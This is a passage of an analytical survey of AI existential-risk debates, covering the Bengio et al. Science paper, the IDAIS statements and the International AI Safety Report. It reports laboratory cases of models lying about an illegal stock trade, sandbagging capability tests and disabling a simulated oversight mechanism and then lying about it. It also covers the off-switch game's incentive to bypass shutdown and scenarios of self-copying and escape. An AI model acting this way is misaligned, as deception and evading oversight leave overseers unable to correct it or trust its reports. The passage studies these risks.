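Other critics suspected the executives' motives. Altman could advertise his product by presenting it as powerful enough to threaten humanity, and the statement committed him to nothing. Meyer thought much of its appeal to company leaders was that it avoided "any concrete actions that could limit the A.I. leaders' future options". The Los Angeles Times reported a similar suspicion from the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who compared the executives' calls for regulation to those of social media companies, which had asked for rules and then gained a say in writing them. Altman had also recently threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the EU's planned AI law, though he soon partly retracted the threat.

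*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) gives several replies. Many of the signers were academics, politicians or members of civil society groups who did not share the executives' financial interests. Companies in dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks of their products. Frightening the public would also be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, because frightened voters tend to demand more of it. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not from neutral observers, but its arguments can be judged on their merits.

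The first reply seems to settle whether experts were really worried, because the list would still include Hinton, Bengio and Russell without the executives. The other two are weaker, because a company can welcome some regulation, especially rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet. The executives' signatures are also poor evidence that they would make any sacrifice to reduce the risk. Two months earlier, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected a text that would have required one. The companies' later actions are a better guide to their intentions. The suspicion also reflects a real effect on the executives' legitimacy. Whatever their motives, they gained some credibility by appearing alongside Turing Award winners as people concerned for humanity's future.

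### Whether extinction distracts from present harm

The most common objection was that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Bender wrote on the day of publication that people should worry about the "real harms" that companies do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in *Terminator*. In an editorial the following month, *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Mitchell had already objected to the pause letter on similar but more personal grounds, saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

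The organisers of both texts denied that people had to choose between dealing with current harms and preparing for future ones. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among the harms it took seriously, and the Center for AI Safety called it "crucial" to deal with harms people were already experiencing. Hendrycks thought that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of current products while preparing for worse. McKibben had more reason than most to fear that talk of extinction by AI might draw public attention away from climate change. He signed because the world had ignored early warnings about the climate, and he hoped it would do better this time.

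Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the objection as an argument with two premises. According to the first, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

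The second premise is that these effects distract from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about extinction. Executives are powerful in many policy debates where nobody mentions extinction. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, as evidence that online searches about AI ethics and funding for ethics organisations had held steady or grown.

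This evidence makes it unlikely that the warnings greatly distracted people from present harms. It is weaker evidence against a small distraction, because attention to present harms could have grown less than it would have without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs may exist. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data, while someone worried about superintelligence might think this useless.

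Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited online between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all the groups would read the same style of writing.

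Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If extinction distracts people, those who had read about it should have given immediate harms lower ratings than the control group did. The effects of the extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms were:

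| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Six of the seven estimates go in the opposite direction from distraction, although only one of these is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second study. Its P value was just above 0.05, and the fall did not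 reappear in the larger third study.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Even so, participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them. A year after the Statement, talk of extinction had evidently not distracted people from bias, misinformation and job losses.

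Some readers overstated this result. A commentator on LessWrong concluded in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The experiments measured the effect of five extra headlines on people who had already lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT. They could not measure the effect of that earlier coverage, because the control group had lived through it too.

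More importantly, the experiments measured individual opinion, while much of the objection is about institutions. A survey respondent can rate concern about both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten. But if a funding agency with $10 million for AI research spends $6 million on loss of control, it has at most $4 million left for discrimination, even if its staff care deeply about both. Journals and summit organisers also have limited space. The *Nature* editorial was largely about this kind of competition. It warned that a narrow group of executives would dominate the debate and that calls for regulation would weaken. Testing whether that happened would require comparing budgets, conference programmes and laws from before and after 2023.

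## The 2024 paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress"

The Center for AI Safety left causes and remedies out of its Statement so that people who disagreed about them could all sign. Almost five months later, 24 researchers addressed both in a short paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The paper described how advanced AI might lead to catastrophe, listed research problems, asked for a share of companies' research budgets and proposed new laws. *Science* published a revised version, with 25 authors, in May 2024.

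### From preprint to journal

The authors released the first version on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Insurance Journal (2023) began its report with the authors' demand that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research money on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, the day before the next summit opened in Seoul. The timing suggests that the authors wanted to reach politicians, as does the title of the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024).

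Bengio and colleagues changed the paper a good deal during peer review for *Science*. The preprint had five research problems, while the final version has nine, in two groups. They also added an estimate of how little AI research is about safety, and a proposal that developers should have to prove their systems safe. The final version is still a four-page argument with no new experiments. By May 2026, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" had 232 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, which is a lot, though many may be only passing mentions.

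The authors called the preprint a "short consensus paper". They kept that phrase in their own copy of the revised text, but added that researchers lacked consensus about how exactly extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The abstract printed in *Science* omits the phrase and mentions only the disagreement about "how to manage them". A consensus paper can report a lack of consensus among researchers, because the 25 authors could agree with one another while the rest of the field did not. "Consensus" here describes the group that wrote the paper and does not indicate how many colleagues would have refused to join.

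### The authors

Seven authors listed affiliations in Canada, seven in the United States, four in Britain, four in China, two in Israel and one in Germany. Five were at Berkeley, and five belonged to Toronto's Vector Institute, as the institute noted in *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024).

Nineteen of the co-authors are computer scientists. Some, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, were already well known for work on AI safety. Others were known for work in other areas: Pieter Abbeel in robotics, Trevor Darrell and Philip Torr in computer vision, and Frank Hutter in automating the design of machine learning systems. Andrew Yao, a theorist at Tsinghua University, is one of three Turing Award winners, with Hinton and Bengio. The paper is better evidence than the 2015 letter that worry about catastrophe had reached mainstream academic machine learning,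 because these researchers endorsed a specific account of catastrophic risk.

The other six authors come from outside computer science. They are the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, the political scientist Qiqi Gao, the public policy scholar Lan Xue, and Ashwin Acharya of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Kahneman won a Nobel Prize for his work on how people make judgements under uncertainty. He died in March 2024, two months before publication, and his co-authors added a note in his memory.

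None of the authors heads a leading AI laboratory, so the suspicion that executives were advertising their own products applies less here than it did to the Statement. Some had ties to industry or government, however. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Hadfield had advised OpenAI until 2023, and Krueger had been a research director at the British government's AI task force.

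### The argument step by step

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" begins with the speed of progress. In 2019, GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, but four years later similar systems could write software. Companies also had the money to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. As evidence, Bengio and colleagues compared the cash and short-term securities of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which totaled $113.8 billion, with the cost of GPT-4, which Sam Altman had put at more than $100 million. At that price, a run 100 times larger would cost $10 billion, which Alphabet could easily afford. A run 1,000 times larger would cost $100 billion, nearly all its reserves, so reaching that scale depends on cheaper computing or outside investors.

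They concluded from this that people must take seriously the possibility of AI that outperforms humans across many critical domains "within this decade or the next". This step in their argument has held up best. In April 2026, Bengio, Yao, Russell and others said at a London meeting that the leading systems finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks. Their text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

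Companies are building systems that plan and act on their own, but nobody knows how to make them reliably pursue what people want. Someone could deliberately give a system harmful goals, but a careful developer could also do so by accident. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Lauro Langosco and others trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. They had rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but it had learned to reach the end of the level, and nobody could have seen the difference during training.

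The paper then argues that people could lose control of such a system. It might gain people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across the world's servers, or plant weaknesses in the code it writes and exploit them later. Or it "may not need to plot for influence". Suppose two firms use AI to run their warehouses and both pay staff to check its decisions. If one firm dismisses the checkers and cuts its prices, the other must follow or lose customers. After enough such choices, AI systems would run important parts of society with little supervision, though nobody had decided that they should.

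The move from unintended goals to loss of control is the weakest part of the argument. An agent that runs past a coin is not trying to gain power. A 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and others, cited in support, proves that under certain conditions most possible rewards make it optimal to keep one's options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. But the theorem is about perfect optimisers, and developers don't pick rewards at random. It shows why power could be useful to a system with almost any goal, but not that a trained model will seek it.

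Swoboda and colleagues discuss the objection that a catastrophe would take many steps, each a checkpoint where people could intervene. A system with badly wrong goals would probably make obvious mistakes in unimportant jobs first, and its owners would then repair it or get rid of it. This objection is strong against stories in which an apparently harmless system suddenly takes over, but weaker against the warehouse example, where each firm has a reason to remove its own checkpoints. It also depends on the system's mistakes being visible, and "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" raises the concern that systems may behave well only while someone is testing them.

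Evidence for the premise about hidden misbehaviour has grown since 2024. Hinton, Yao, Russell and others met in Shanghai in July 2025 and declared that some existing systems show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts" (statement reproduced on the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*). That makes the premise much harder to dismiss as theory. The worst outcome the paper describes, an irreversible loss of control, also requires a system that can keep resisting after people have noticed and are trying to stop it.

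Finally, Bengio and colleagues argue that too little research goes into preventing these outcomes. They estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, based on an online research almanac they consulted in February 2024 and a 2022 report by Helen Toner and Acharya for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Toner and Acharya looked at three areas: robustness, interpretability and how systems learn goals from rewards. The estimate leaves out unpublished work at companies.

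A low share isn't enough to show that safety is neglected, either. If AI researchers published 100,000 papers in a year, 1–3% would be 1,000 to 3,000 papers, which might be plenty for an easy problem. The better argument is that the problems are hard and that making models larger will not automatically solve them. The authors admitted that they did not know whether technical work could solve them in time.

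### Two lists of research problems

The authors hoped that work on the first list would lead to AI that is reliably safe:

- Oversight and honesty: people judge a system by its answers, and a more capable system may get better at giving false answers that look right. Researchers need ways to check work that is too long or too difficult for the checker.
- Robustness: systems behave unpredictably in new situations. In a 2022 experiment that the authors cite, researchers trained an opponent that beat a superhuman Go program by leading it into positions it misjudged.
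- Interpretability and transparency: nobody can yet read off from a model's internal calculations why it gave a particular answer, so developers have to test large models by trial and error.
- Inclusive AI development: developers need methods to reduce bias and to take account of the values of the many groups their systems affect.
- Emerging challenges: future systems may fail in ways known so far only from theory or the laboratory, such as pretending to obey, or interfering with the mechanism that rewards or stops them.

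The second list has work that would help governments regulate AI, or limit the damage if safety measures fail:

- Evaluating dangerous capabilities: testers try to find out whether a model can, say, break into computers or help someone make a pathogen. A successful attempt proves that the model has the ability, but a failed one doesn't prove that it lacks it, since a better prompt might have worked.
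- Evaluating alignment: this is about what a system is inclined to do with its abilities. It is harder to test, because a system that recognises a test may behave differently during it.
- Risk assessment: the same model may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so assessors have to consider who will use it and what protections exist.
- Resilience: society needs ways to detect and withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks, propaganda campaigns and biological attacks.

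Academics had worked on most of the topics in the first list for years. Bengio and colleagues cite papers on flawed rewards from NeurIPS in 2020 and ICLR in 2022, and a survey of interpretability from a 2023 academic conference. For inclusive development, they cite a 1986 chapter by the economist Amartya Sen on social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. AI ethics researchers had also long studied bias.

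The topics on the second list were less familiar at universities. On dangerous capabilities, the paper mainly cites work by companies, non-profits and think tanks, including Google DeepMind and RAND. It also cites an Apollo Research report in which a model acting as a stock trader used an illegal tip and then lied about it to its manager. Silva and Oduro found very few papers on deceptive behaviour and dangerous capabilities, so these topics are a fairer test than the first list of whether academics changed direction. Risk assessment was an old discipline, but its specialists had mostly studied other industries.

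The emerging challenges fall somewhere between, because a few academics had studied them in theory. In 2017 three of the paper's later authors, Anca Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, worked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell on what they called the off-switch game. A robot is considering an action but does not know whether its owner would want it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The robot has three options:

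- Act at once: the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switch itself off: the value is 0.
- Wait and let the owner decide: the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the owner knows something it doesn't. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the owner wrongly stops good actions 10% of the time, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot has a reason to bypass the switch. A machine should therefore remain uncertain about what people want. Building that uncertainty into a large language model is still an open problem, which illustrates why "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called for breakthroughs.

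### The demand for one third

Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They gave no calculation for the fraction and described the amount only as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", although a company that spent one third on safety could still spend twice as much on everything else.

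The same fraction appears in a statement from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that also includes the Shanghai and London meetings. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN agency ITU, dates the first meeting to 18–20 October 2023, just before the preprint came out. Six people both signed that statement and co-wrote the paper: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Hadfield, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang. The fraction probably came from this small group, and it looks more like a memorable round number than an estimate of what the research would cost.

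A hypothetical company that spends $9 billion a year on AI research and development, including $300 million on safety, devotes 3.3% of that budget to safety. To raise the share to one third without increasing the total, it would have to spend $3 billion on safety and cut its other work from $8.7 billion to $6 billion. To reach one third without cutting other work, it would have to increase the total budget to $13.05 billion and spend $4.35 billion on safety, more than 14 times the current amount.

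How close a company is to the target depends on what counts as safety. Suppose the $300 million pays only for interpretability and tests of dangerous capabilities, and the company spends another $1.2 billion on blocking harmful answers, testing for bias, protecting privacy and training its models to follow instructions. "Safety and ethical use" could cover all of this, in which case the company would already be spending $1.5 billion, or 16.7%, which is half the target.

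Even a well-meaning company would find some work hard to classify. Amodei, Christiano and others developed training on human preferences partly as a safety method, and it later helped make ChatGPT popular. A company could reasonably count the cost of such work as either safety or product development. The paper offered no accounting rules and named no auditor, so a company could meet the demand mostly by relabelling its work, much as some applicants had done for the 2015 grants.

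The scientists at the first dialogue defined the spending target more narrowly. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they wanted leading developers to spend a third on "AI safety" and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. They did not mention ethical use in the developers' target, so much of the extra $1.2 billion in the example might not count.

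Some readers missed that the recommendation applied only to AI budgets. Verdict (2023) reported that businesses should spend a third of their total research and development budgets on AI safety and governance. If the company in the example spent $30 billion on research of all kinds, a third would be $10 billion, more than its entire AI budget.

The best argument for the demand is that it gave outsiders a simple figure for judging companies that professed concern about AI risk. The demand's main weakness is that nobody had shown such a sum could be spent well. There were few trained safety researchers in 2023, and a sudden increase in funding would probably have raised their salaries faster than it produced results. A target that rose over several years, as universities trained more researchers, would have been easier to defend.

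### Rules that tighten with capabilities

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that developers of the most powerful systems should carry the burden of proof on safety. A developer would write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The paper cites examples from air traffic control, medical infusion pumps and military equipment. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and would relax if progress slowed, so regulators would not have to predict its speed. Until such laws exist, companies should make if-then commitments, stating exactly which safety measures they will take if they find specified dangerous capabilities in their systems. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, to pause it and to demand security that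 could withstand state-backed hackers. Small and predictable models, including most of those that academics build, would not face the stricter rules. Russell rejected the objection that such rules would be too burdensome for companies, saying in the University of Oxford press release, "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies". The proposals share a weakness with the research agenda. Safety cases and automatic triggers both depend on tests that can rule out dangerous capabilities, and the paper says that existing tests cannot do this.

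### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series. Eight of the *Science* paper's 25 authors signed at least one of the first three statements. By June 2026 there had been five dialogues:

| Dialogue | Main concern | Main proposals |
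|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, shutdown procedures, one third of research spending |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Weak international preparation | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
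| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers | Safety checks before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Protection of infrastructure, testing before release, limits on access, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

These statements resemble the *Science* paper more than the Statement on AI Risk, because participants draft them together over two or three days. But the organisers decide whom to invite. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, told Silicon UK that there had been "remarkable agreement" about safety and red lines. Agreement is less surprising among participants who came because they already take the subject seriously.

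The series is most informative about China. At Ditchley Park, 19 people, including several prominent Chinese scientists, declared that AI might pose an existential risk within decades. The Beijing signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Worry about extreme AI risk is therefore not confined to the West, although the signatures don't show how common it is among Chinese researchers. The organisers also took the Beijing proposals to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, though that might well have been politeness.

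The Beijing red lines are more concrete than anything in the *Science* paper. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It would also rule out systems that give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their creators about any of this. Another red line, against actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence, would be much harder to enforce because inspectors could easily disagree about what is undue.

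In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. They wanted each developer to show its own government that its systems would not cross the Beijing red lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. This is essentially the safety case from the *Science* paper, with an agreed list of what the developer must rule out. Futurism complained that the Venice statement was detailed about remedies but "relatively vague" about what the risks were and how they might arise, and critics of the Statement on AI Risk had made a similar complaint.

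The later London statement mentions loss of control, the main concern of the *Science* paper, only briefly at the end, as one of the future dangers. The scientists concentrated instead on criminals, terrorists and lone attackers. They predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and thought that some damage was already likely. They also asked governments to fund sustained safety research, but did not say what share of spending it should get.

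The urgency of the threat explains much of this change. Tsinghua University's copy of the statement mentions that AI could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Politics may also have helped, because non-state attackers threaten both the United States and China, and the two governments can work against them without either having to admit that its own companies' systems are dangerous.

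## The International AI Safety Report

In the *Science* paper and at the dialogues, Bengio and other scientists made recommendations to governments and companies. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose writers are not allowed to recommend policies. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks or be adapted to do so.

### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

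Thirty countries and representatives of the EU and the UN agreed on the report's mandate at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as Bengio recounts in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work. Its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Britain will keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home, according to the UK government (2025).

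An interim report came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul. Its 75 contributors had only about six months to prepare it. Bengio (2024) admitted in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that they had therefore left out many important issues or covered them only briefly. He wanted the next report to give more space to unequal access to AI's benefits around the world and to AI's effect on the environment.

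The first full report, with 96 contributors, followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The writers had finished on 5 December. Before the report was published, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. In a note added at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that on one test of abstract reasoning, o3 had achieved a breakthrough that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since his team assessed the risks.

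The team published two shorter updates later that year, evidently because an annual report could go out of date before it appeared. The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), described how AI's capabilities had changed. The best systems could now complete, with 50% reliability, software tasks that take a person over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), covered safeguards. Developers had found better ways to train and monitor models, but it was often unclear how much harm these measures prevented.

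The second full report appeared on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before a summit in Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which used evidence published before December 2025. It added forecasts and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which range from stagnation to a sharp acceleration.

### Who decides the wording

The chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and text, under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). He also appoints the senior advisers. Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. Many nominees are academics. Some have been officials, such as the EU's nominee from the European AI Office, and Japan's nominee works for Sony. If the panel can't agree on a passage, the chair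 decides, and a member who still disagrees can ask for a note in the report.

Since October 2025 the team has also stated that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy. This protects the writers and also the nominees, who can comment on a chapter about cyberattacks, for example, without committing their governments to anything in it.

Bengio modeled the report on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the IPCC gives governments much more power. Scientists write its long reports, then delegates from the member governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus. A government can't easily dispute the findings later, because its own delegates accepted them. But the process takes time, and delegates may weaken a finding that embarrasses their country. Each round of IPCC reports takes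 several years, which would be too slow for AI. Bengio's first report missed an important development in under two months.

*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford proposal for a separate UN panel, suggests a compromise. An advisory council could amend the text by a two-thirds majority, and would approve the final report by the same majority if it failed to reach consensus. The panel for the 2026 report had 32 seats, for 29 countries and three international organisations. If some of the 32 disliked a sentence, the outcome would depend heavily on the procedure:

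- With the IPCC's line-by-line approval, one determined member could hold the sentence up.
- With the Oxford proposal, it would take 22 votes to change it, if everyone voted.
- With Bengio's rules, he could keep it even if all 32 objected.

He would be unwise to do that often, because the members also have the job of promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. But the rules prevent any government from deleting a finding, and they also mean that no government has accepted one. A minister who dislikes a passage can therefore dismiss it as the opinion of Bengio's team and cite the report's own disclaimer in support.

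Only one member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used the interim report's appendix for dissent. He found the report's general tone "excessively negative". He thought readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever people did, and that policymakers would then take less notice. He also asked for more on education, democracy and the spread of information, and on checking AI systems for their effects on human rights before anyone develops or deploys them. He called the omission of this last topic significant.

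Neither full report has such an appendix. The members may have agreed more by then, or the writers may have addressed their objections in the text.

### How the wording on loss of control changed

The rules require the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Loss of control is a good test, because experts disagree about it more than about most other risks. The three editions describe it as follows:

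| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents | AI operates outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible" |
| Current systems | No significant risk, by "broad agreement" | No meaningful risk of AI actively undermining control | "Early signs of relevant capabilities", but too weak to cause it |
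| Experts' views of the likelihood | Implausible, likely, or "low-likelihood" but severe | Implausible, likely, or "modest-likelihood" but severe | Implausible, or "sufficiently likely" to merit attention |
| Worst outcome | Hypothetical "catastrophic harm to humans" | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity, according to some experts | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity, according to some experts |

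The third row is the most puzzling. In 2024 the middle group of experts saw a low likelihood of loss of control, and in 2025 a modest one. The 2026 report merged this group with those who thought loss of control likely. The reports cite no survey for these changes, so a reader can't tell whether expert opinion changed or only the wording did. Not all the changes suggest greater alarm, because the 2026 summary of expert opinion no longer includes people who simply expect loss of control to happen.

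The treatment of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk also changed. The interim report noted that the signatories had not explicitly mentioned loss of control, and added that scientists' opinions could not replace research. The 2025 report said that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign. Both claims are accurate, but the interim report warned readers not to rely on the signatures, while the 2025 report used them to show that eminent people take the risk seriously.

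The evidence changed more than the wording did. In 2024 much of it was mathematical, and most of the proofs, like the theorem cited in the *Science* paper, had the weakness of assuming randomly chosen goals. The January 2025 report cited tests in which an outside organisation found that OpenAI's o1 model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. The 2026 report cited a series of laboratory experiments. Some models recognised that they were being tested, and some scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about what it had done.

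That last experiment shows more about what the model can do than about what it is inclined to do, because a model instructed to succeed at all costs is arguably following its instructions. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues allow for this objection by separating three conditions for loss of control: a system must have the necessary abilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. They judged that agents at the time still lost track of long tasks, and that no system could yet combine the necessary abilities reliably in the real world.

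Bengio told Transformer at the launch that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". That fairly describes deception in the laboratory, but the report still relied on extrapolation for loss of control itself.

Phrases such as "some experts" are the main weakness of the report's method, because the same sentence could be used whether five experts in a hundred thought extinction plausible or ninety did. Some passages on employment are more informative. The interim report describes a dramatic fall in the demand for labour as a scenario that economists considered "relatively fringe", which at least gives a rough idea of the numbers. The 2026 report explains what divides economists on the same question. Those who expect modest effects and those who expect collapsing wages often disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people, and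 about whether new kinds of work will appear. Policymakers can watch for both. The section on loss of control also traces the dispute to different expectations about AI's future abilities, its behaviour and how people will use it, but these are much harder to observe in advance.

### Research questions instead of recommendations

The 2024 rules require the reports to be neutral on policy, so they describe "challenges for policymakers" rather than recommend policies. The most important is the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may adopt measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. On loss of control, the reports note that keeping AI out of critical systems could reduce its benefits and that letting it in could increase the risk if safeguards fail, but they don't say which is worse.

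The interim report was less careful to avoid giving advice. Its conclusion appealed to the precautionary principle, called for consensus as a matter of urgency, and called for resources to study and reduce the risks. This amounts to advice, though it falls well short of the spending target in the *Science* paper published the same month.

The team is much freer with advice to researchers. In his note on o3, Bengio called new evidence about its implications "an urgent priority for AI research in the coming weeks and months". The 2025 section on loss of control also lists what researchers don't know and ought to find out:

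- what current systems can do, and how fast the relevant abilities are improving
- which abilities a system would need to escape control
- how often current systems are misaligned, meaning that they behave in ways that conflict with what people intend
- when alignment becomes easier, and when harder, as systems become more capable
- whether more realistic mathematical models still predict that AI would undermine control

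The International AI Safety Report added that hardly anyone had studied "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI and stop checking them. It called especially for evidence from independent evaluators, since a company has a financial interest in the results of testing its own products.

By 2026 researchers had made progress on some of this, especially on misaligned behaviour in the laboratory. But the 2026 International AI Safety Report still cites a lack of detailed work on how a loss of control would happen, and it raises the new question of how capable a model must be before governments should make safeguards compulsory. The section mostly leaves out passive loss of control, with a footnote referring readers to a new chapter on human autonomy.

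Each risk section in the 2026 report includes a part on evidence gaps, written "to guide future research". Academics could work on many of these gaps without access to a company's models. For example, few countries outside the United States have data on which occupations use AI, and an economist could link such data to hiring and wages. There is also little evidence on which measures protect workers, and studies of retraining have had mixed results.

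The lists fall short as a research agenda because they don't rank the gaps, estimate what it would cost to fill them or suggest who should do it. A funder with money for three projects would get little help in choosing them. The committee behind the Singapore Consensus used the 2025 report as one of its starting points for a proper agenda. It is also hard to credit the lists with the work that followed. The 2025 report cites tests for scheming that OpenAI had already commissioned, so research on that topic had begun before the report came out.

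### The United States withdraws its support

The US government nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce for the interim report and the 2025 report. The 2026 report lists 29 nominating countries, the same as in 2025 except for the United States. Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

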